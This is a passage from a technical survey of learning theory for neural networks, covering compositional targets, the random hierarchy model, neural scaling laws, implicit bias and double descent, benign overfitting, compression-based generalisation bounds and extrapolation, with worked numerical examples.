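The exponent does not depend on the total number of input variables. The effective smoothness $b_i^*$ accounts for later steps that make an earlier one rougher. A later function with smoothness 1/2, such as a square root near zero, halves the effective smoothness of every step before it.

For 100 inputs that combine in pairs through Lipschitz functions, the squared error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so reaching an error of 0.01 takes about $10^4$ examples instead of $10^{102}$. For a sum of 100 Lipschitz functions of one variable each, reaching the same error takes about $10^3$ examples. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can achieve a better exponent for the whole class.

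The hardest step determines the rate because errors pass from one step to the next in a controlled way. Suppose no function in the target magnifies differences between its inputs by more than a factor $C$. If the inputs to step $i$ are off by $\delta_{i-1}$, and the learned version of that step adds an error of $\varepsilon_i$, then its outputs are off by at most

$$\delta_i \le C\,\delta_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i$$

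With few steps and a moderate $C$, a target made of parts that are easy to learn is therefore itself easy to learn.

Not every method benefits from structure in the target function. Consider targets of the form $h(x_1 + \dots + x_d)$, where $h$ is a function of one variable with smoothness $b \le 1$. Schmidt-Hieber proved that the error of wavelet estimators, which represent a function as a sum of fixed wave-like pieces, can shrink no faster than $n^{-2b/(2b+d)}$ for these targets. A neural network achieves the rate $n^{-2b/(2b+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

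Nagler and Langer combined composition with low intrinsic dimension. In their target functions, a component may have many inputs, as long as the values it receives lie on a low-dimensional set. Measured activity in the hidden layers of trained networks tends to concentrate on such sets, which makes this assumption plausible. The component with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness again sets the rate. Suppose the components have dimensions 2, 6 and 10, with smoothness 1, 2 and 10. The ratios are 2, 3 and 1, so the six-dimensional component sets the rate at $n^{-0.4}$, and reaching an error of 0.01 takes about $10^5$ examples.

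These figures describe how the amount of data needed grows and are not usable sample sizes. Schmidt-Hieber's upper bound contains a factor of $(\ln n)^3$, which is about 780 at $n = 10^4$, although Schmidt-Hieber thinks the factor is probably an artefact of the proof. Nagler and Langer note that earlier bounds for fully connected networks contained $(\ln n)^4$. For a Lipschitz target with ten inputs, a bound with this factor gets worse with more data until $n$ passes $10^{10}$. Nagler and Langer's bound avoids this by reducing the logarithmic factor.

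A bigger gap is that neither theorem shows that gradient descent would find the kind of network it describes. Both results are about networks that reach, or nearly reach, the lowest possible training loss for a network of a suitable size, without being told which inputs belong together.

### The random hierarchy model

To study what gradient descent does with compositional data, Cagnetta, Petrini and their colleagues invented a family of artificial classification problems called the random hierarchy model. It generates each input from its label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. The label expands into a string of $s$ symbols, each symbol expands in the same way, and this continues for $L$ levels. Every symbol has $m$ alternative expansions, called synonyms, and the model picks one at random each time. The lists of synonyms are also random, except that two symbols never share an expansion,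 so every input has only one possible label.

An input has $d = s^L$ symbols, and with $n_c$ classes the number of different inputs is

$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

This grows exponentially with $d$. But deep networks trained by stochastic gradient descent needed only about

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L = n_c\, d^{\,\ln m/\ln s}$$

examples, which is a power of $d$. Cagnetta and colleagues count a problem as learned when the test error falls below a tenth of the error from random guessing.

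For example, with ten classes, an alphabet of ten symbols, ten synonyms per symbol, each a pair of symbols ($s = 2$), and four levels, each input is a string of 16 symbols. There are 100 possible pairs, and the ten symbols with ten synonyms each use every pair exactly once, so all $10^{16}$ strings are valid inputs. The formula gives $P^* = 10 \times 10^4 = 10^5$ examples for an error below 9%, or one string in $10^{11}$. With a fifth level, there are $10^{32}$ strings of 32 symbols, but the network needs only ten times as many examples, $10^6$.

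Smoothness and intrinsic dimension can't explain this result, because the inputs fill the whole space, the label depends on all the symbols, and changing a single symbol often changes the label.

Weak correlations between short strings and labels seem to explain this. Because the rules are random, a given pair in a given position may appear slightly more often in one class than in another. Its synonyms are correlated with that class to exactly the same degree, since they all come from the same symbol one level up. Once a sample is large enough to distinguish these correlations from chance, a network can use them to group the synonyms. It can then treat the 16 symbols as eight, the eight as four, and so on up to the label.

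Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by swapping pairs for their synonyms in the input and measuring how much the activity in the network's layers changed. The swaps stopped changing the activity at a sample size of about $P^*$, which also matched the size at which the correlations become detectable. For a simplified network, they proved that grouping synonyms and detecting the correlations must happen at the same sample size.

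Two-layer networks did not learn this solution. In tests with two-level hierarchies, the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to $P_{\max}$. Deep networks in the lazy regime failed in the same way, even when their layers matched the hierarchy. Depth therefore helps only if training can change the features that the layers compute.

Hierarchy alone is not enough either. Suppose 0 expands into 00 or 11, and 1 expands into 01 or 10. The model allows these rules, which make the label the parity of the string (whether it has an even or odd number of 1s). If all strings are equally likely, no part smaller than the whole string correlates with the label. A network that relies on such correlations would have none to start from, even though the target is a composition of simple functions. The formula for $P^*$ describes typical random rules, and how closely real images and texts resemble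 them is an empirical question.

### Scaling laws and the dimension of the data

Measurements on real networks also show the error falling as a power of the sample size. Over a wide range, the test loss of language models and image classifiers roughly follows a scaling law,

$$L(n) = E + B\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model could not know exactly which word comes next. Halving the rest of the loss takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data. This is four times as much if $\alpha = 0.5$ and about a thousand times if $\alpha = 0.1$. Similar laws hold for the number of weights in the network.

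Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the exponent comes from the intrinsic dimension $d$ of the data. In their account, a network with $W$ weights divides the data surface into about $W$ regions, each about $W^{-1/d}$ wide. A ReLU network is linear within each region. A straight line departs from a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of the region's width, and squaring that again for the squared error gives the fourth power. The loss therefore falls as

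$$\big(W^{-1/d}\big)^4 = W^{-4/d}$$

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the size of the training set. The distance from a new input to the nearest of $n$ training inputs is about $n^{-1/d}$, so the same reasoning gives $n^{-4/d}$. (The exponent differs from Stone's for $b = 2$, which is $4/(4+d)$, because the training outputs here contain no noise.)

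To test the idea, Sharma and Kaplan measured the exponent and the dimension separately. They estimated the dimension from the activity in a network's last hidden layer, by comparing each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next few. The second-nearest neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the nearest in two dimensions, but only 1.4% farther in 50 dimensions. If the theory is right, the estimated dimension should equal $4/\alpha$.

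| Data | $4/\alpha$ | Measured dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, three inputs | 3.3 | 2.98 |
| Artificial, six inputs | 4.9 | 5.31 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 8 | about 8 |
| Text, GPT-type models | about 53 | above 90 |

In the artificial cases, a random "teacher" network computed the outputs and "student" networks of various sizes learned to reproduce them. The agreement was close for 2 to 19 inputs. When the target was the sum of a three-input function and a six-input function, the exponent matched the prediction for the six-dimensional part alone, although the full data had about nine dimensions. Schmidt-Hieber's rate behaves the same way for sums. The CIFAR-10 figures combine results from other groups, and Sharma and Kaplan do not regard them as a clean comparison. However, their own smaller networks also fitted the prediction quite well on those photographs.

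The equation $\alpha = 4/d$ failed for text. Sharma and Kaplan had allowed for this by predicting only that $\alpha$ is at least about $4/d$, since a target with extra structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. The inequality holds for text, but it is a weak test, because a network that learns faster than $4/d$ for any reason would satisfy it. Their method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20. When they used tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single passage instead of many texts, the estimate dropped to about 7, so it isn't clear that text has one intrinsic dimension.

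Bahri and colleagues likewise found a close match to $4/d$ with artificial teachers, but a "less clear" relationship on standard image collections. They found other evidence that the inputs matter more than the labels. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to the images of CIFAR-10 strongly affected it. Both results would be expected if the network is mainly learning the shape of the data surface.

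### Exponents from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for language, calculating the scaling exponent from two properties of a text collection. The correlation between tokens $r$ places apart falls roughly as $r^{-\beta}$. Uncertainty about the next token also falls as a reader uses more of the preceding text, and after $r$ tokens the reduction still possible is roughly proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$.

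A sample of $n$ tokens estimates a correlation with a random error of about $n^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $r$ is detectable only if it is larger than this error, which limits the usable distance to about

$$r^* = n^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model makes good use of all the text within that distance and none beyond it, the reducible part of its loss is proportional to $(r^*)^{-\gamma}$, so

$$L(n) - E \propto n^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

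More data therefore helps mainly by making longer contexts useful. This is similar to the random hierarchy model, where learning also begins once correlations can be distinguished from sampling noise.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, $\gamma$ is 0.325 and $\beta$ is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is $0.325/(2 \times 0.88)$, or about 0.185. Ten times as much text should extend the usable context 3.7 times and reduce the reducible loss by about 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained language models from scratch on samples of different sizes, and the losses fell at rates consistent with both predictions. The loss curves for different context lengths also nearly coincided when rescaled using $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which is a more demanding test than matching one slope.

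However, the prediction depends partly on the networks. Long contexts almost never repeat, so Cagnetta and colleagues could not estimate $\gamma$ by counting and instead estimated it from the losses of their best-trained models. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which supports treating it as a property of the text. The tests also reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context, while the largest language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the shorter range. It would be surprising if one exponent held up to the scale of the largest models.

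### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none, whereas many explanations of scaling laws start from a power law in the data, such as correlations that decay as $r^{-\beta}$. They built a network of about 8,000 points and some 50,000 links, in which every pair of points was equally likely to be linked. They then trained a small transformer (the type of neural network used for language models) to predict the next point in a random walk that followed each available link with equal probability. Neither the links nor the walk contains a power law.

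The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. An exponential curve fitted the measurements worse, with 24 times the squared error. A simple table that counts how often one point follows another would have an exponent of 1, so the transformer's excess loss shrank more slowly than the table's would. So at least some of the exponent must come from the network and its training rather than the difficulty of the data.

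Barkeshli and colleagues think the explanation from intrinsic dimension does not apply here, because separate tokens have no obvious surface to lie on. That objection is not decisive, since Sharma and Kaplan measured dimension inside the trained network and not in the raw tokens. The experiment also does not refute the account based on text statistics, because it shows only that power laws can arise in another way, not that they do so in language.

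Measured exponents also depend on whether the fit includes $E$. Many studies fit a straight line to the logarithm of the loss, which amounts to setting $E = 0$. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this nearly halved the exponent for model size in one series of language models. When $E$ was included, fits to published measurements of DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave exponents for dataset size of mostly 0.3 to 0.6, well above the 0.141 and 0.185 from text statistics. Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract a constant from the loss in their rescaled curves, so their exponents may also be too low.

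Another proposal attributes the exponent to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in small models the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 whenever a softmax layer must produce sharply peaked probabilities, whether or not the data contain power laws. This result shows preliminary agreement with the losses of open language models and with the Chinchilla measurements. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalises it, hypothesising that common mechanisms determine the exponents and the data affect only coefficients such as $B$.

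These accounts may partly explain different quantities. Large language models usually see each piece of text once, so doubling the data also doubles the number of training steps, and the softmax explanation is about the steps. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by data rather than computation. A law about training steps describes how quickly gradient descent proceeds, rather than how much a model can learn from a sample about unseen inputs.

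Researchers have not settled what determines the exponents of the power laws. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists data dimension, task structure, the architecture and the training algorithm among the possible sources. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) treats the origin of the power laws and the conditions under which they break down as open problems, and notes that the necessary experiments are too expensive for most researchers.

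The clearest disagreement is over whether different data produce different exponents. The results from the two text collections are inconclusive, because their predicted exponents differ by 0.044 with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028. For image classifiers, the noise experiment by Bahri and colleagues is stronger evidence that the data matter, because only the images changed, not the network or the labels.

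## Which fitting function training selects

A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples exactly in infinitely many ways. These fits can disagree on any other input, so the model's predictions there depend on which fit the training procedure returns.

### One example and two weights

Take a linear model with two weights, $h(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and output 5. The model fits the example exactly if

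$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$$

The weights (1, 2) satisfy this equation, and so do (5, 0). At the new input (1, 0), the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts 5. Any other prediction $c$ is possible too, because the weights $(c, (5-c)/2)$ also fit.

Gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights at each step by

$$-\eta\,(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2)$$

so every step is a multiple of the training input. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at zero, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and so on, halving the error each time and converging to (1, 2). Gradient descent from zero can't reach (5, 0), which doesn't lie on that line. Of all the exact fits, (1, 2) has the smallest norm (the Euclidean length of the list of weights), about 2.2 compared with 5 for (5, 0).

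The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than examples, as Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, prove. Starting from zero, gradient descent only ever adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. Any other exact fit differs from the result $w$ by a vector $v$ perpendicular to every training input, so by Pythagoras

$$\|w + v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$$

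and the other fit has the larger norm. This preference is an implicit bias of gradient descent, since nothing in the loss rewards small weights.

The solution (1, 2) also depends on other choices that the data do not determine. If gradient descent starts at (4, −2), it ends at (5, 0), because it never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the training input. If we record the second feature in units twice as large, the training input becomes (1, 1), and gradient descent from zero reaches (2.5, 2.5) and predicts 2.5 at (1, 0). In the original units, a procedure that minimised the sum of the absolute values of the weights would choose (0, 2.5) and predict 0 at (1, 0).

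### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, first with the true labels and then with a random label for each photograph, using the same training settings. The table shows two of their networks, both trained without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

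| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels and then got 0.11% of the test images right. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

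In this experiment, gradient descent itself found the fits to random labels. Applying the classical theory only to the functions that gradient descent can reach therefore does not explain why networks generalise. Explicit regularisation does not explain it either. Adding random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

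The two networks in the table have about the same number of weights and both fit the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points. The architecture therefore strongly affects which fitting function training selects.

A small norm does not explain such differences. Zhang and colleagues also used a kernel method to compute the least-norm exact fit to MNIST, and this fit got 1.2% of the test digits wrong. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the error fell to 0.6%, even though the norm of the fit rose from 220 to 390. As with the change of units in the two-weight example, norms can be compared only between fits that represent the inputs in the same way.

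### Why uniform convergence fails for exact fits to noise

Suppose that a random 10% of labels are wrong, in training and in later use. Then even the true rule has a risk of 10%, and no classifier can do better. A function $h$ that fits the noisy sample exactly has a training error of zero, so its generalisation gap is

$$R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h) = R_P(h) \ge 0.1$$

for 100 examples or for 100 billion. In a class with uniform convergence, all the gaps shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this argument to show that a learner which keeps fitting the noise exactly can't owe its success to a small gap.

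In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) applied uniform convergence only to the classifiers that gradient descent returns, in examples where all of these had a risk below some small $\varepsilon$. The resulting bound on the gap between risk and error on the training sample was still larger than $1-\varepsilon$. Because the risks are so low, a gap that large is possible only if some of the classifiers get nearly every example in some sample wrong. Each classifier has only a few such samples, but they differ between classifiers, and uniform convergence requires samples that are representative for all the classifiers at once.

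These examples do not rule out every use of uniform convergence. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* notes that it may still work if gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) limits the class to exact fits with a small norm and bounds their risk instead of the gap. This gives guarantees for least-norm linear models on noisy data.

Other proofs do not use uniform convergence. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, exactly fits any sample without duplicate inputs. With two classes and 10% noise, its risk tends to $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, studied a rule that does better in high dimensions. It divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with training inputs at the corners, and interpolates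 linearly between the corner labels. If one corner of a region in $d$ dimensions has a wrong label, nearest neighbour is wrong on about $1/d$ of the region and the new rule on about $1/2^d$. In ten dimensions, these fractions are about a tenth and a thousandth.

They also proved that another exact fit can achieve the best possible rate for noisy data. This fit is a weighted average in which a neighbour's weight grows without limit as its distance shrinks to zero. Each mislabelled example still has a small pocket of wrong answers around it. As the sample grows, the probability that an input falls in any of these pockets becomes tiny, but the pockets come arbitrarily close to every input. This may be one reason random tests rarely reveal the tiny image changes that fool a classifier, while a deliberate search finds them easily.

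### Double descent

In the textbook picture, risk follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets more parameters. Risk falls while the model is too simple for the target, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the point where the model fits its sample exactly. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with weighted sums of $N$ random wave-shaped features and took the least-norm solution whenever several fitted equally well. The risk followed the U and peaked at $N = 10{,}000$, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the risk fell again, below the lowest point of the U.

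They found the same shape for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for fully connected networks. The test error of a network with ten outputs and 4,000 training images peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons.

In the two-weight example, a model with only the first weight has one exact fit, $w_1 = 5$. Adding the second weight allows the exact fit (1, 2), which has less than half the norm. A model at the peak likewise has barely enough parameters for an exact fit, and it may need huge coefficients to pass through every noisy point. A larger model has many exact fits, and the one with the least norm is smoother. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points on a line, the norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

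This explains the linear models, where the procedure is designed to pick the least-norm fit. For networks with several trained layers, the curves are consistent with a preference for small norms, but that preference is a conjecture.

Double descent also occurs in models other than neural networks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to at least 1989. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a reanalysis of several simpler methods in which the curve becomes U-shaped again when plotted against effective rather than raw parameters. The reanalysis does not cover deep networks.

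A second descent can also occur during a single training run. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. In the first 100 passes through the data, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. Over the next several thousand passes, it also fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. After about 7,000 passes, the test loss began to fall again even though the network still fitted the wrong labels.

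The two smaller networks fitted the sample equally well by the end but showed no such recovery. In the largest network, activity for mislabelled images of a class had separated from activity for correctly labelled ones, which could let it store the errors without affecting its other answers. But the middle network separated them about as well, so separation alone does not produce the recovery.

Many current models never come close to fitting their training data exactly. Language models that use training computation most efficiently are trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, which puts them on the classical side of the peak.

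### When a linear model overfits benignly

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) works out when the least-norm fit to noisy outputs has a nearly optimal risk. The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over different directions. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances, and suppose that the first $k$ directions are strong and the rest weak. The effective number of weak directions is

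$$R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

which is simply their number if they all have the same variance. With $n$ examples and output noise of variance $\sigma^2$, fitting the noise adds an expected squared error of about

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\Big)$$

up to constant factors. Overfitting is benign if the strong directions are few compared with $n$ and the weak ones are many.

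For example, take 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions with variance 1 that determine the target, and a million weak directions with variance 0.00001. The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 10, but the weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of only about 0.01. Changing the weak weights to fit an error of size $\sigma$ in one training output therefore shifts the prediction at a new input by about $0.01/10 = 0.001$ times $\sigma$. A thousand such shifts with random signs add up to about $0.03\sigma$, or $0.001\sigma^2$ in squared error. Estimating the ten strong weights from noisy data adds another $0.01\sigma^2$.

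With 2,000 weak directions and the same total variance, the fit would spread the noise over far fewer directions, and the noise would then add about $\sigma^2$. Too much total variance in the weak directions also hurts, because the least-norm fit uses them to explain part of the signal. In the example, this shrinks the strong weights by about $10/1{,}010$, or 1%. If the total weak variance were 1,000 instead of 10, they would shrink by half.

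These conditions are restrictive. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, the extra error vanishes as the sample grows only if the variances fall off slowly, within tight limits. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to fits that minimise other norms, and finds that for the sum of absolute weights, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are normally distributed. Exact fits to noise are therefore harmless only when the procedure's bias suits the data.

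### Soft inductive biases

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. A hypothesis class can exclude functions outright, as a class of straight lines excludes curves. A soft inductive bias excludes nothing but prefers some functions to others that fit equally well. The running example is a polynomial of high order, $f(x) = \sum_j w_jx^j$, with the loss

$$\text{data fit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

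The penalty grows with the order $j$, so the polynomial uses high powers only if the data demand them.

Suppose the data are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and $\gamma = 10$. Both $x$ and $x^{10}$ fit, with penalties of 10 and ten billion. The exact fit with the lowest penalty is $0.9x + 0.09x^2 + 0.009x^3 + \dots$, because spreading the weight over several powers reduces the sum of squares. It predicts 0.47 at $x = 0.5$, where the line gives 0.5, so Wilson's statement that such a model will choose the straight line when the data lie on one is nearly but not exactly right. With $\gamma = 2$, the lowest-penalty fit predicts 0.33 at the same point, so even here somebody has to choose how strong the bias should be.

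Wilson's polynomial of order 150 describes structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise perfectly, as Zhang's networks did. On three problems, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15 at every sample size. A Gaussian process, an older method from statistics, reproduces the results on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

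For neural networks, Wilson attributes most of the bias to the architecture instead of the optimiser. Wilson proposes that in a large network, weight settings that fit the data and generalise well take up far more volume than those that fit but generalise badly, so almost any search will end up at a good one. Gradient descent on the full training set does nearly as well as the usual version with random batches, which supports this proposal but shows only that random batches are dispensable. In another study, researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and the results were competitive with gradient descent. This is stronger evidence, but guessing weights is feasible only for small problems.

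### Bounds from compression

The formal part of Wilson's case is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, someone assigns each function $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with weights that sum to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, every function then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_P(h) \le \hat{R}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

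The proof uses a union bound that divides the allowed failure probability $\delta$ unequally, giving each function $h$ a share $P(h)\,\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the margin for each share. Functions with a larger prior weight get a narrower margin, and the shares sum to at most $\delta$ even if the class is infinite.

One way to choose the prior is to fix a code for functions in which no code word is the beginning of another, and give a function with a code of $L$ bits the weight $2^{-L}$. Such weights never sum to more than 1. If a trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence the gap is at most

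$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000\ln 2 + \ln 20}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.26$$

Zhang's Inception network, stored as 1.6 million 32-bit numbers, would get a useless margin of 19. The margin falls below 1 only if the code is shorter than about 144,000 bits.

Unlike VC dimension, this bound can differ between true and random labels. Random labels have no short code, so a function that reproduces 50,000 of them from ten classes almost certainly takes about 166,000 bits to describe. The bound's margin is then about 1.07, so it correctly guarantees nothing. On real labels, the same architecture can get a useful guarantee if the trained network compresses well.

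PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply the same idea to a probability distribution $Q$ over functions. They replace $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $Q$ and the prior, which measures how far $Q$ departs from it. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, $Q$ can cover all of them, and the divergence then doesn't include the bits needed to single one out.

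In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a nontrivial PAC-Bayes bound for a small network with randomly drawn weights, trained on MNIST. Wilson cites a later bound that limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with 95% confidence. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that bounds obtained by compressing a network hold for the compressed network but not necessarily for the original. Wilson replies that the compressed networks often perform nearly as well, so the bounds still apply to useful models.

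### Bounds for language models

The first nontrivial generalisation bounds for language models came in 2024 and relied on extreme compression. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) obtained guarantees for models that efficiently balance the number of weights against the amount of training text, by storing each weight in about 4 bits. The compressed size then grows in proportion to the number of weights, regardless of what the model has learned.

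Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training process instead. A "student" model generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A "teacher" model, which learns from real text, selects one of them by a rule that makes the selected batch look like a random sample of the teacher's own output. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its number in the list of candidates. Anyone with the initial student, the seed and the recorded numbers can rebuild the final student exactly. With $Q_t$ for the teacher and $P_t$ for the student at step $t$, the total length is about

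$$L \approx \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in bits. A step costs almost nothing if the two models already agree.

With 20 tokens of real text per weight, this takes about 1 bit per weight. The bound on the gap in loss per token is

$$C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt{2})\sqrt{C}$$

where $C$ is roughly $L\ln 2$ divided by the number of training tokens, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\Sigma$ measures the variation of the loss. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and without the $\Sigma$ term, the gap comes to about 0.64 at 1 bit per weight and 2.0 at 4 bits. A gap of 0.64 would let the model give the correct next token, on a typical prediction, about half as much probability on new text as on its training text. This is a real guarantee, but still a loose one.

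The bound gets tighter as models grow, up to the billion-parameter scale. Larger models also need shorter codes to reach a given loss. Qiu and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, the guaranteed gap will vanish with scale, but this is an extrapolation. When they trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, in line with the gradual overfitting that repetition causes.

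The guarantee applies to the student, which learned from the teacher's selections, and not to the teacher. It covers only the average loss on text from the same source as the training data.

### Is it simplicity that explains generalisation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that accounts like Wilson's change the meaning of simplicity. The classical theorems are about simple classes of functions, while in the new accounts a single function is simple if it has a small norm or a short description. They know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation, and they doubt that a general one can exist, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

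The countable-hypothesis bound uses code length, which is a property of a single function, but it also requires a prior that does not depend on the sample, so it is not a counterexample. Suppose someone looked at the 60,000 training digits and then designed a language in which the lookup table for those digits has a one-bit code. The formula would give the table a margin below 0.01, although its true gap is about 0.9.

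If we choose the language before seeing the data, at most $2^{10{,}000}$ functions can have codes of 10,000 bits or fewer. The union bound for a class of that size gives each member the same margin of 0.26. A short code therefore helps only because it places the function in a small class chosen in advance. The guarantee would be just as valid if the short codes belonged to wildly irregular functions, but those functions would almost certainly all fail to fit real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right about this, and they accordingly describe Wilson's bound as a form of structural risk minimisation.

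They also say that the link to generalisation in such bounds depends on an assumption about the learning problem. That claim is too strong for a particular trained network. If we fix the code before training, the network's measured training error and compressed size give the bound for any target function, provided the data are i.i.d. We need an assumption only to predict before training that a network will find a fit that is short in the chosen language, or to explain afterwards why it did.

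Wilson argues that the choice of programming language matters little, because a translator between two languages usually takes a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. This is convincing for language models but less so for small samples. With 50,000 images, one extra kilobyte raises the margin in the worked example from 0.26 to 0.35.

Wilson's claim that the older bounds account for benign overfitting is true in Wilson's sense of the term, where a model able to fit noise generalises well when the data have structure. The bounds explain much less about models that fit noisy data exactly. If 10% of 50,000 labels from ten classes are wrong at random, specifying the errors takes about 39,000 bits. No code fixed in advance can then be expected to bring the bound on the risk below about 0.52, even for a network whose actual risk is close to the 10% minimum. Results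 like those for linear models explain such cases better, because they describe how fitting the noise affects predictions instead of counting the bits needed to store it.

Functions that fit real data often have short descriptions in the languages people use, and Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible explanations. The world itself may be simple, people may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or particular domains, such as natural images, may have their own statistical structure. They find the first explanation hard to believe as such a general claim. The third has some experimental support. Damien Teney and others, whom they cite, found that the bias of standard ReLU networks is close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, including learning from tabular data.

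## What learned functions do outside the range of their data

A learned function also gives outputs for inputs far outside the range of its training data. In a plain network, those outputs depend heavily on the activation function, the fixed nonlinearity $\sigma$ in each neuron.

### Straight lines and plateaus

Far enough from the origin in any fixed direction $v$, the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer follows a straight line. For an input $tv$, neuron $i$ computes $t(w_i \cdot v) + b_i$ before applying the ReLU, and this value changes sign at most once as $t$ grows. Beyond the last sign change, every neuron's output is either zero or a straight line in $t$, so the network's output, which is a weighted sum of these, is also a straight line in $t$.

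This argument gives no indication of how far out the last bend lies, and it fails for infinitely wide networks, which can have infinitely many bends. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a stronger result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move. For each direction $v$ there is a slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any step $h > 0$,

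$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \varepsilon \qquad \text{at a distance } t = O(1/\varepsilon)$$

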